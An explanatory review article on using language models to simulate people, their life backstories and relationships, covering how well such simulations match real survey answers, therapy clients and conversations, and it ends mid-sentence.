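# Simulating people and their relationships with language models: consistency, fidelity and the validity of synthetic social data

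## What simulated personas and relationship backstories are

A large language model can simulate a person. Someone writes a description of that person, places it before a question or conversation, and treats the model's output as the person's words. The description is called a *persona*. It can be one line ("a 34-year-old nurse with moderate depression") or a page of traits, and the person can be real or invented. A *backstory* is a persona written as an account of the person's life, usually in the first person. A *relationship backstory* describes what two simulated people have been through together. Social scientists, clinical educators and AI developers use these simulations to produce more survey answers, therapy sessions and everyday conversations than they could easily collect from people. How closely the results resemble what people would actually have said is disputed.

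### How a description steers a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the preceding text, which researchers call the *context*. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: after "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. A persona is a context that researchers choose to shift these probabilities, which they call *conditioning* the model.

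A backstory should shift a model's answers towards what such a person would say because the training text came from many authors, and each author's beliefs tend to be consistent. To predict the rest of a document well, a model therefore has to use clues about who is writing. Andreas (2022) tested this on a small scale in *Language Models as Agent Models*, generating 10,000 documents of ten statements each from three types of imaginary author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. No document named its author. A small neural network trained only to predict these documents still reproduced the mixture. Of the documents it generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only the author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the author type with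 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through a document. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A documents, the network produced A statements 89% of the time.

Real text is messier. One of Andreas's samples from a 2022 model has a narrator who never ate grilled cheese until after the death of a mother who always used to make it. But the same idea carries over, and Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write it as a formula. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *u* the next utterance, and *z* everything unstated about the speaker, such as beliefs, mood and goals. Then

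p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The context makes some speakers more likely than others, and each speaker is more likely to say some things than others. A persona works by narrowing p(z | c), the probability distribution over speakers z given the context c.

A short persona does little to narrow down whom the model is simulating. Millions of people fit any handful of demographic traits, so a model given the same traits twice may produce a woman with two brothers the first time and an only child the second. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not an error, because the experimenter has sampled two different people who both fit the persona. They advise adding each new detail the model generates to the context, or starting from a long backstory.

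The argument also depends on the training text, and people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country. Argyle and colleagues take their personas from a nationally representative survey, which corrects the mix of people but not the answers the model produces for each. They explicitly make no claim to simulate a specific individual. If conditioning works, it produces the right spread of answers for people who match the description.

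### Base models, assistants and difficult people

The reasoning so far applies to *base models*, which developers train only to continue text. The chat systems most people know are *instruction-tuned*, which means developers have trained them further to follow instructions and be helpful. The usual way to simulate a person is to tell an instruction-tuned model to play one, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes.

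Kang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models with people on a travel-planning task in which the traveller has a private list of ten wishes, such as outdoor seating because of Covid. When the other party opened by asking how the traveller was, the human traveller said they were alright, and the base model replied in much the same way. The instruction-tuned model immediately mentioned a day in town, Covid-friendly places and outdoor seats. On average, instruction-tuned simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per utterance, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of the gap is a measurement artefact, because instruction-tuned models repeat the list's wording, which the labelling software detects more easily than paraphrases. Kang's doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), attributes this behaviour to the method, since an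 assistant model playing a user produces an assistant's version of how a user ought to behave.

The mismatch should be worst for people who are selfish, evasive or in distress, since developers reward assistants for being the opposite. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output, deducted points whenever a character departed from its assigned traits. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, and selfishness is much more common in family quarrels than villainy. Because the study tested only chat models, its results are consistent with assistant training causing the mismatch but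 can't rule out other causes.

Therapy simulations show something similar. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated clients who disclose too readily, accept a therapist's reinterpretations without resistance and resolve their core problem within one session. Real clients go silent, change the subject, or talk freely about bad sleep while avoiding the subject of their childhood. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts found a simulated client in distress too agreeable and too grammatical.

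Researchers disagree about the cause. Kang and colleagues blame assistant training, which implies that using a base model would solve the problem. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) attributes it to a lack of authentic client resistance in the original training text and proposes training on examples of resistant clients. If that is right, a base model would not help much. Kang and colleagues tested five sets of conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogue, so their results do not show which explanation is right for therapy. Base models also produce output that sometimes goes off topic and can drift from the speaker's goal over a long conversation.

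### What it means for a simulation to be good

People praise simulated dialogue as "realistic" but mean different things by it. Suppose a model is given a short relationship backstory in which Ruth and Daniel are siblings who have not spoken for six years, since Daniel sold their late mother's house without telling Ruth. Ruth's persona describes a proud, short-tempered retired teacher, and Daniel's describes a builder who jokes when uneasy. The model writes their first phone call since the rift. Ruth is curt and Daniel jokes. Ruth brings up the house, Daniel admits he was ashamed of some debts, each says how much they have missed the other, and they agree to meet on Sunday.

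*Persona alignment* is how well a simulated person's words and choices match the persona, as Ruth's curtness and Daniel's jokes do. *Consistency* means that a person's statements don't contradict each other or the persona. The call is consistent as long as nothing said in it contradicts the sale of the house or the figure of six years. If Ruth were mild and patient, she could get every fact right and still match her persona badly.

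Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) formally define consistency and faithfulness in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*. A set of persona statements is consistent if no part of it implies that another part is false. A dialogue *D* is faithful to a persona if P(π | D) ≥ P(π) for every statement π in the persona. In other words, the dialogue must not make any of the statements less probable. A dialogue in which a vegetarian talks about loving steak breaks this rule. On its own, the rule is lenient, since a dialogue in which Daniel discussed only the weather would satisfy it.

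*Believability* is how plausible human readers find the person or the dialogue, and readers may well find this call moving. *Fidelity* is how closely the simulation matches the real people it stands for. Suppose a researcher obtains recordings of first calls between siblings after long estrangements. In most of them, nobody mentions the quarrel, the talk stays on a relative's funeral, and the call is over in four minutes. The simulated call then has low fidelity, however many readers it convinced. One real pair may have reconciled just as Ruth and Daniel do, but a hundred simulated pairs that all did so would still misrepresent how such calls usually go.

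*Validity* is whether the data support a particular conclusion or use. The call might work well for testing whether transcription software can separate two speakers. But it cannot support an estimate of how often estranged siblings reconcile, and it would be poor practice for a family mediator who needs to learn to handle silence.

Something very similar happens with simulated psychiatric patients, which developers assess mainly by having clinicians rate how plausible the transcripts are. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared symptom questionnaires filled in by 17 models acting as patients with those of real respondents who had the same total score. Real people reach the same total through different symptoms. Insomnia and loss of interest may make up most of one person's score, and poor concentration and a sense of worthlessness most of another's. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times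 less. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, at the higher totals, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of items, while real respondents did so for 10 to 15%. Any one of these simulated patients might seem plausible in a transcript, but a trainee who practised on fifty of them would keep seeing much the same mix of symptoms.

Kang and colleagues explain why judges miss this. In one Turing test, judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. Judges who could not tell the two apart would have picked the model half the time, so these judges distinguished model from human fairly well but mislabeled them. A simulator that always produces the most typically human reply will win such a test but will not resemble a population, because real people often say untypical things.

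### From crowd-written profiles to a simulated town

This line of work began with attempts to fix chatbots that had no stable character. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) attributed the problem to training on dialogue from many speakers at once, and built the PersonaChat dataset to address it. Paid online workers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, working from a sample that described a vegetarian swimmer whose father used to work for Ford. Other workers were paired at random, and each took on a persona and got to know their partner, producing 10,907 dialogues. Because the speakers were strangers playing invented people, the dialogues contain no shared past, and they show how people act a part more than how they talk as themselves.

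For each participant in several large US surveys, Argyle and colleagues wrote a few first-person sentences on ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and had GPT-3 continue the text with an answer. They called these sentences backstories, though they are much less detailed than the life narratives the word now covers. They proposed judging the resulting "silicon sample" by its *algorithmic fidelity*, which has four criteria. The first is a test of believability, in which readers should be unable to tell the answers from human ones. Two more concern persona alignment. Readers should be able to guess the persona from the answer, and the answer should follow the form and tone of the context. Only the remaining criterion, that ideas, demographics and behaviour should be related as they are in human data, is about fidelity as defined above. GPT-3 already did well on the believability test.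 Evaluators who read four-word descriptions of the US parties judged 61.7% of the human lists to be human, and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced relationships between simulated personas in *Generative Agents*. They filled a small game town with 25 simulated residents and gave each one a paragraph describing their occupation and ties to the others. Software recorded each resident's experiences, retrieved entries by relevance, recency and importance, and had the model use them to draw broader conclusions and make daily plans. The researchers gave one resident the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, invitations spread, one resident asked another to come as a date, and a group turned up at the right time. The researchers aimed for believability, in the sense that an animated Disney character is believable, and did not compare the town with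 a real one. They reported that some residents spoke too formally.

### Uses, and the evidence each one needs

In social research, simulated people answer questionnaires as *synthetic respondents* or take part in experiments. A *digital twin* simulates one particular person, using that person's own interviews or earlier answers. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Kang's dissertation puts recruited participants at $18 to $61 an hour and a simulated one at about two cents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) separates exploratory uses, such as spotting a confusing question before fieldwork, from confirmatory ones, where the simulated answers count as findings about people. A rough resemblance may be enough for a pilot, but confirmatory work needs much stronger evidence from comparisons with human answers. Researchers have to test population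 averages and individual answers separately, because a model can get the averages right and most individuals wrong.

Simulated clients used to train therapists need to behave like real ones. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) gave 25 graduate students voice conversations with simulated patients over five weeks and randomly varied what followed each session. Students rated the review most useful when it combined AI feedback with reflection on particular remarks, at 5.90 out of 7 compared with 4.61 for the plainest version. In the session after that combined review, however, they asked fewer strong questions. The trial provides evidence about how to run a debriefing, but it doesn't show whether the patients resembled real ones. Reading the transcripts cannot settle this either, because "a convincing response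 can still encode an implausible patient" (*MyMentorLLM*, 2026). Recordings of real sessions provide more direct evidence.

Developers also use simulated conversations as training data. Jandaghi and colleagues used one model to write about 20,000 persona-based dialogues and other models to screen them for quality, toxicity and faithfulness to the persona. These automatic checks catch contradictions, such as a vegetarian persona who loves steak, but they cannot show that people talk this way. They also do not measure what a system learns from dialogues in which nobody refuses, gets upset or ends the conversation abruptly.

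The last main use is testing AI systems, and often training them too. A *user simulator* plays the human so that a developer can run an assistant through thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. The simulator has to rank assistants as people would, even if it is not lifelike in every respect. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests this by comparing simulated and human ratings of the same assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* trained assistants on conversations with different simulators, then had human participants choose between the resulting assistants.

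## How a single persona and its life story are generated

There are four common ways to write a persona, and each gives the model more text than the last. The simplest is a list of demographic traits taken from a survey or census. A chat model can expand that list into a profile. A base model can write a life story in answer to an open question, or answer a series of interview questions about an invented life. A language model makes up nearly everything beyond the original list. Studies that compare the methods disagree about whether the extra detail brings answers closer to those of real people. Much of the disagreement is explained by whether a base model or a chat model wrote the persona and answered the questions.

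### Trait lists and the profiles that models write from them

Giving a model a list of a person's traits does not reliably bring its answers closer to that person's. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models several demographic traits of real Americans who had taken the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and compared the models' answers with the real ones. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, the personas did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it significantly worse. They also moved errors from some demographic groups to others, so a researcher who checks only the overall score could miss a group whose simulated answers had become less accurate.

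Part of the problem is that a few traits determine too much of how a persona answers. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured this across three model families and three US surveys. With standard persona prompts, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among real people, and opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. Real partisans often disagree with their party on some issue, but the simulated ones did so too rarely.

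Asking a chat model to fill in the rest of a persona's life can introduce a different distortion. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a profile that the chat version of Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote for a white man over 65 with a postgraduate degree and a household income of $10,000 to $20,000. The profile describes a retired university teacher who hikes, photographs landscapes, loves spending time with his grandchildren and is grateful for his blessings. His income appears once, and nothing else suggests that money is short.

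Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how model-written personas affect simulated opinion. They generated about a million personas in four tiers. The lowest tier contained only demographic traits, a model wrote more of the description in each higher tier, and the top tier was a free-form portrait. Six models answered as these personas in simulated US presidential elections and on OpinionQA, a collection of opinion-poll questions. The more of the persona a model had written, the further the results moved from the real ones, usually towards the political left.

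They suggest that the tone of the writing causes this. The model-written personas were very positive and contained almost no words for hardship, social difficulty or bad experiences. If job losses, illness and grudges disappear from the life stories, the opinions people form in response to them are likely to disappear too. However, the personas in the higher tiers were both longer and more cheerful, so the design cannot separate the effect of more detail from the effect of a more positive tone.

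### Anthology: life stories from a base model

Anthology, a four-step method from Moon and colleagues (2024), generates life stories with a base model, which has not been trained to be pleasant.

The first is to collect stories. The researchers gave davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, a short question asking someone to talk about their age, upbringing, formative events and interests, followed by the word "Answer". They kept the wording plain because academic language produced better-educated narrators. This produced about 10,000 stories. One narrator, in their sixties, remembers going to school hungry, breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, and a mother who could not resist roses at 29 cents a stem. The retired teacher's profile has no such details. But base models are also harder to control. In another story, the narrator's biological mother moves in when the narrator is 16, but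 the narrator later writes of never having had a mother. One paragraph in that story also stops mid-sentence.

The second step is to estimate each narrator's demographics, since a life story may never mention income or race. A chat model, GPT-4o, first extracts any age, income and education that the story states explicitly. For anything still missing, Llama 3 reads the story and answers a multiple-choice demographic question 40 times, which gives a spread of possible answers. If 36 of the 40 answers are "65 or older", the software records a probability of 0.9 for that age group.

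Third, the software matches stories to the people in a real survey. The match between respondent *i* and story *j* is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

w(i, j) = P(trait 1 of *i* | story *j*) × P(trait 2 of *i* | story *j*) × …

Suppose Joan and Carl are two respondents over 65. Joan has no degree and Carl has one. The top half of this table gives the probabilities for two stories.

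| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator is 65 or older | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Narrator has a degree | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Match with Joan (no degree) | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Match with Carl (degree) | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

*Greedy matching* gives each respondent the story that fits them best, even if someone else already has it, so Joan and Carl both get story A. *Maximum-weight matching* uses each story at most once and maximizes the total match score. Giving A to Joan and B to Carl scores 0.64, while the reverse scores 0.76, so Joan gets B even though A matches her better. Greedy matching produces closer individual matches, but it can give many people in a simulated sample the same few stories.

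Whichever method they use, the researchers then add the respondent's real traits to the matched story, so Anthology supplements the trait list rather than replacing it. Finally, a base model answers the survey as each persona, with its previous answers in the context.

### How much the life stories improved survey answers

Moon and colleagues (2024) compared the simulated answers with three surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, using six to eight questions from each. Their main measure was the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance answers must move along the scale to turn the simulated distribution into the human one, so zero is a perfect match. They also split the human respondents into random halves and measured the distance between the halves, because even two samples of people differ by chance. The table compares greedily matched life stories with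 the better of two trait-list formats.

| | Biomedicine and food | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, trait list | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, trait list | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, life stories helped on every survey but closed only 4% to 14% of the gap between the trait list and the human halves. With Mixtral, they did worse than a trait list on two of the three surveys. The abstract reports improvements of up to 18% in matching answer distributions and 27% in consistency. These figures correspond to the paper's comparison of greedy matching with randomly assigned stories, so they show the value of careful matching more than the value of stories over trait lists.

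The method also worked better for some groups than for others. On the biomedical survey with Llama, the distance was 0.200 for respondents under 50 and 0.303 for those over 65. It was 0.233 for white respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. Smaller groups have noisier human data, which explains some of the gap, but the researchers point out that these groups also have fewer stories to match from. They suggest generating more stories for them.

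### Interviewing an invented person

A life story generated from a single open question can only get so long before it becomes incoherent. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, replaced the single question with a simulated interview. They asked base models open-ended questions from the American Voices Project, a US oral-history study, one at a time. Each new answer continues a transcript of all the previous questions and answers, so a childhood described in the first answer can shape a career described in the sixth.

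A chat model then checks each answer and rejects it if it contradicts an earlier one, as when a narrator born and raised in California later claims to have always lived in another state. It also rejects answers that do not belong in an interview, such as computer code or answers in which the narrator starts asking the questions. The base model then generates a new answer. The chat model does not judge whether an answer is pleasant or likely, and it never rewrites one, so the wording remains the base model's. This check allowed the researchers to produce about 41,000 stories. They average around 2,500 tokens, and the longest are ten times the length of a typical Anthology story.

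The researchers wanted to know whether such a persona answers as a member of a group would, or as an outsider imagines members would, so they chose questions about how US partisans see each other. In one Pew survey, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings was about 1.6 points for each party. The simulated gaps were smaller, and how much each type of persona widened them depended on the model. With Mistral-Small, a trait list written as questions and answers produced gaps of 0.05 and 0.12, Anthology stories produced gaps of about 1.0 for both parties, and interviews produced gaps of 1.02 and 1.07. Nearly all of the improvement came from having a life story of either kind. With Mixtral-8x22B, Anthology stories were hardly better than the trait list, at 0.71 and 0.60, and interviews raised the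 gaps to 1.26 and 1.32.

Across five base models and three studies of partisanship, the interview stories came closest to the human data most often. With Qwen2.5-72B, however, Anthology stories matched the Republicans' answers more closely, at a distance of 0.083 compared with 0.140 for the interview stories.

Kang and colleagues (2025) also varied parts of the method one at a time, using questions about how hostile people believe the other party to be. Going from one interview question to ten lengthened the average story from about 600 words to 2,100 and reduced the distance from human answers. Increasing the pool from 2,500 stories to 41,000 also reduced the distance. Using the critic to remove contradictory and stray text cut it by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans, which suggests that a long story is less useful if it is inconsistent.

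*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) is a free web platform that lets researchers use these methods without writing code. It has a database of 35,000 backstories, each with estimated probabilities for age, race, party and other traits. A user writes a questionnaire, specifies the respondents and picks a model. The platform can choose the stories that best fit the target group, but this favours narrators who most obviously belong to the group and could make the sample more stereotypical than the group itself. For samples of up to 50, it can instead divide the places between subgroups, such as women aged 18 to 24, and assign each story at most once.

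On the same three Pew surveys, a small base model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139 with greedily matched backstories, compared with 0.235, 0.346 and 0.180 with the better trait list. The backstories closed 41% to 50% of the gap between that list and the human halves, far more than Anthology's original stories did, although the two tests used different models. Correlations between a persona's answers improved less reliably, and on the AI survey they were further from the human ones than with one of the trait lists. Yu and colleagues also bypassed the platform's own ways of selecting respondents. They ran the questions without any demographic filter and then matched the personas to Pew's records of individual respondents, which a user planning a new survey would not yet have.

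### More detail, or the wrong model?

These results appear to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that more model-written detail made simulations worse. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, argue that the findings are compatible because Li and colleagues measured an effect of instruction tuning and mistakenly attributed it to language models in general. They call this the "Lake Wobegon Effect", after the fictional town where all the children are above average. A chat model trained to be positive writes about people with few troubles, so its simulated population leaves out most real people.

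The Anthology results offer a partial test because they separate the model that writes the story from the model that answers the survey. Moon and colleagues (2024) also tried stories that a chat model wrote from respondents' demographics, while a base model still answered the survey. On the political survey, these stories did worse than the better trait list with both answering models. With Llama, the distance was 0.419 for the chat-written stories, compared with 0.348 for the trait list and 0.313 for base-model stories. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that chat-written detail distorts political opinion. On less political subjects, the harm was small or absent. With Mixtral, the chat-written stories gave the best results of any method on biomedicine and on AI.

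The choice of model to answer the survey mattered much more than the choice of model to write the life stories. On the biomedical survey with Llama, replacing base-model stories with chat-written ones raised the distance from 0.227 to 0.244. Keeping the base-model stories but having the chat version of Llama answer raised it to 0.413. A well-written persona cannot compensate for a model that answers everything like an assistant. This supports the 2026 reply to Li and colleagues but does not settle the matter, because none of these studies reran the election forecasts with base models both writing the stories and answering the questions.

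A rich backstory is also not enough by itself, even with a base model. Moon and colleagues (2026) simulated the dictator game, in which one player decides how to share a sum of money with another, and measured how much more people gave to supporters of their own party than to opponents. They supplemented the persona with the year of the original experiment and a consistency step that repeated the persona's identity and party. The following gaps are for Mistral-Small, averaged across the two parties.

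| | 2014 experiment | 2019 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.67 | 2.40 |
| Interview backstory, with year and reminders | 0.72 | 2.38 |
| Trait list, with year and reminders | 0.47 | 1.96 |
| Interview backstory alone | 0.33 | 1.14 |

The complete method came very close to the human figures, but a plain trait list with the year and reminders did better than a long backstory without either. With a long life story, the model's responses can evidently stop reflecting the player's party, the one fact that matters in this game.

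Trait lists make simulated people too predictable, and a more basic objection to backstories is that they may correct this mainly by adding randomness. Bang and colleagues found that backstories weakened the excessive correlations mainly by making answers noisier, as did raising the sampling temperature or instructing the model to be diverse. With Qwen models, ten-day test–retest reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement disappeared.

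The Wasserstein distances in the Pew results compare one whole group's answers with another's, so they would not reveal a persona who supports a policy one day and opposes it the next. Such inconsistency may be tolerable when estimating overall opinion, but it is a serious defect in a persona who has to hold a conversation or take part in several rounds of a study. Asking each persona the same questions twice would be an easy way to check for it.

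### Building a set of personas that matches a population

Even if each life story is good, the personas as a group may not represent the population. Anthology and Anamnesis both correct the demographic mix, but two groups with the same ages, incomes and education can hold very different opinions. Newer methods therefore try to match people's opinions and behavior as well as their demographics.

Bang and colleagues draw on political science research on how loosely most people's opinions fit together. Their Latent-Predisposition Personas each have a level of political engagement, a set of priorities among values, and particular issues on which they depart from their party. Less engaged personas depart more often. Because these differences are fixed, a persona should disagree with its party on the same issues every time rather than at random. The method then sharpens each persona's answers to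 make them more stable, and adjusts the whole set to match a survey's published totals and its breakdown by party. Because of this adjustment, matching those totals is not evidence that the personas are realistic, which can only be tested on questions or breakdowns that the adjustment did not use.

*Data-driven* personas take their detail from records of what people have said or done. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) concludes that a persona's value comes mainly from this evidence, provided it represents the target population, and much less from the richness of the text. It recommends first using any existing answers from the target survey, because these carried over better to new questions and helped demographic groups more evenly. Moon and colleagues consider real interviews another promising source, but they cost more to collect and are hard to share because of privacy.

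This helps to explain why results on "richer" personas conflict. One description may record a person's earlier answers, which give the model information about that person, while another of the same length contains hobbies that a chat model invented. Invented detail can at best help the model to imitate one coherent person instead of an average of many, as the base-model stories seem to do when a critic has removed the contradictions. It cannot show what a particular respondent believes. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "why richer personas fail to deliver individual fidelity", reaches the same conclusion about individuals.

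### Whether base models are still the better choice

Most of the evidence for base models comes from one group at Berkeley, which tested models from 2023 to 2025. Newer training methods may have widened the gap. Kang's dissertation compares base models with their later versions by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts a text, so lower is better. On human conversations from Reddit, instruction tuning raised the perplexity of Mistral-Small from about 11 to 13. The perplexity of Qwen3-14B rose from about 13 to 86 in the reasoning version, which developers had further trained to work through problems step by step. A model that predicts ordinary human writing this poorly is unlikely to produce it without help, although predicting Reddit comments is not the same as simulating a survey respondent.

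Independent work gives a more mixed picture. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, found that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where most people give the same answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base models with post-trained versions of the same models and distinguishes two tasks. A model can *emulate* respondents by answering as each of them, or *estimate* what share of people would choose each option. The two kinds of model have different strengths on these tasks. Earlier work had found that models describe the spread of opinion more accurately than they reproduce it by answering as one persona at a time, so a researcher who only wants a percentage may not need to simulate individual people.

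Chat models can also get an average right while understating how much people differ. Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which GPT-4o wrote expert reflections on each backstory and reasoned before answering. Its gaps in party ratings, 1.26 and 1.49, were closer to the human gap of 1.6 than those of most base models. But its simulated partisans were so alike that the standardised effect (the gap divided by the spread of answers) was 3.6 and 3.8 instead of about 2.2. A researcher using these data to plan an experiment would expect a much clearer result than real participants would give, and would probably recruit too few of them.

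Backstories can still help when only a chat model is available, which is often the case because companies release far fewer base models. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model, pick the funnier captions in 49 *New Yorker* cartoon contests. The caption that people had preferred received 52.0% of the model's votes with short demographic descriptions and 59.8% with full backstories. The majority vote was right in 51.0% of contests with the short descriptions and 59.2% with backstories, but 49 contests are too few for this difference to be conclusive. The test measured shared taste in jokes and counted agreement with the crowd as success, so it provides little evidence about whether a chat model can play people who disagree with the crowd.

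## How relationships and shared histories are generated, and whether readers believe them

Simulating a relationship takes more than two good personas. If Ruth is a retired teacher and Daniel is a builder, they could be siblings, or he could just be mending her roof, so the prompt has to say that they are siblings. It also needs an event they both remember, such as the sale of their mother's house, something Daniel knows and Ruth does not, such as how much he owed at the time, and a reason for one of them to ring after six years of silence. Researchers have automated all of these steps, usually by having a language model invent the material and people check some of it.

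### Giving two characters a relationship and a past

Several later projects reuse the characters from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a text-based environment where simulated people meet and pursue social goals. GPT-4 wrote 40 characters, each with an age, occupation, personality, values, some public facts and a secret. It also generated 90 relationships between them and 90 scenarios, which the researchers checked by hand.

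Each relationship is one of five types, which determine what the characters know about each other. Relatives, friends and romantic partners can see everything in each other's profile except the secret. Acquaintances can see only the name, occupation, pronouns and public facts, and strangers can see nothing. The scenario gives the characters a reason to talk. In one, both know that an antique chair is for sale at $100, but each sees only their own target price, $80 for the buyer and $90 for the seller. On each turn a character can speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave, and the conversation stops after 20 turns. These rules do not by themselves give old friends shared memories, such as a holiday or a quarrel.

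*Conversation Chronicles* (Jang, Boo and Kim, 2023) gives each pair of speakers a shared past by generating a series of conversations between them. The dataset has 200,000 episodes of five conversations each. The researchers took short event descriptions from an existing dataset and linked related events into chains of five, using a classifier trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. They then chose a random time gap between each conversation and the next, from "a few hours later" to "a couple of years later". Given the five events, ChatGPT picked the most suitable relationship from a list of ten, then wrote each conversation based on the relationship, the current event, the time gap and the earlier events.

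The mix of relationships therefore reflects ChatGPT's choices. Classmates make up 33% of the pairs and neighbours 25%, compared with 7% for married couples and 3% for parents and children. Siblings and ordinary friends are not on the list, so Ruth and Daniel could not appear in this dataset. The time gaps are also artificial, with all five lengths about equally common. Each episode has four gaps, so if they were drawn independently, about 59% of episodes would contain at least one gap of a couple of years.

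People who read 5,000 of the episodes still rated them highly, with averages of 4.40 out of 5 for how well the dialogue reflected the relationship and 4.46 for how well it reflected the time gap. These scores mainly measure whether ChatGPT followed its instructions, so a dialogue can score 5 on both even if real neighbours never talk that way.

Another option is to write the history first and store it. In *PerLTQA*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to generate 141 character profiles and 1,339 relationships in 50 categories, and then descriptions of 4,501 events involving those relationships, averaging 313 words each. ChatGPT then wrote dialogues, each based on a stored event. The researchers checked random samples and removed contradictions between a character's memories. However, each dialogue is between a character and an AI assistant, so it shows a person telling an outsider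 about the past rather than two people talking about something they both lived through.

### One writer or two speakers

A model can write both sides of a conversation at once, as ChatGPT did for Conversation Chronicles, or two copies of a model can take turns, each given only its own character's information. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods, which it called "script" and "agents" modes, using SOTOPIA's characters and scenarios. It also tested a "mindreaders" mode, in which the copies took turns but were also given each other's goals and secrets. The researchers ran 450 simulations in each mode with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-4 scored how fully the characters achieved their goals.

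Characters achieved more of their goals in script and mindreaders mode than in agents mode. The reason is clear in a task where two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, have to find out whether they have a friend in common. In one script, a guest makes some small talk and then asks whether the other knows Jacob, who turns out to be the mutual friend. The model could pick that name because it had read both lists, while two separate agents have to work through the names. On a scale from 0 for the start of the conversation to 1 for the end, the mutual friend's name first came up at 0.13 on average in scripts and at 0.39 between agents.

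The modes also differed when characters haggled over something advertised online. Scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for agents, who often left when a deal looked unlikely. Knowing the other side's target price does not fully explain the gap, because mindreaders knew it too and still did significantly worse than scripts at bargaining. A single model writing both characters seems to steer the story towards agreement. The study did not include human buyers and sellers, so it is unclear which figure is more realistic.

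Yet when human judges compared a script with a dialogue between agents, they tended to find the script more natural. The agents were wordy and repetitive, and asking them to be brief did not easily fix this. A reader who sees only the transcript may not notice that a guest guessed Jacob's name suspiciously early. The problem is likely to be worse in families, where a quarrel often depends on what one person has kept from another. A model that writes both sides of Ruth and Daniel's call has the debts in its input from the first line, so it can have Ruth ask about money at the right moment.

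A model can also learn these habits. Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and then had it play one character at a time. Its dialogue became as natural as the scripts, and the share of negotiations ending in a sale rose from 30% to 93%, which the researchers attribute to agreeableness rather than negotiating skill. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, because it had learned to name a likely friend early, which doesn't work when the other character's list of friends is hidden.

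Researchers often don't report which method they used. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had to read the code of Park and colleagues' simulated town to discover that the initial version generated its conversations as scripts. They propose that every study publish a "simulation card" with details like this.

None of this means that taking turns is an inherently weaker method. *SPASM* (2026) contains a short proof that it can do everything a single writer can. Let λ be the model, its settings and its prompt. When one writer produces a dialogue of turns x₁ to x_T, the probability of the whole dialogue is

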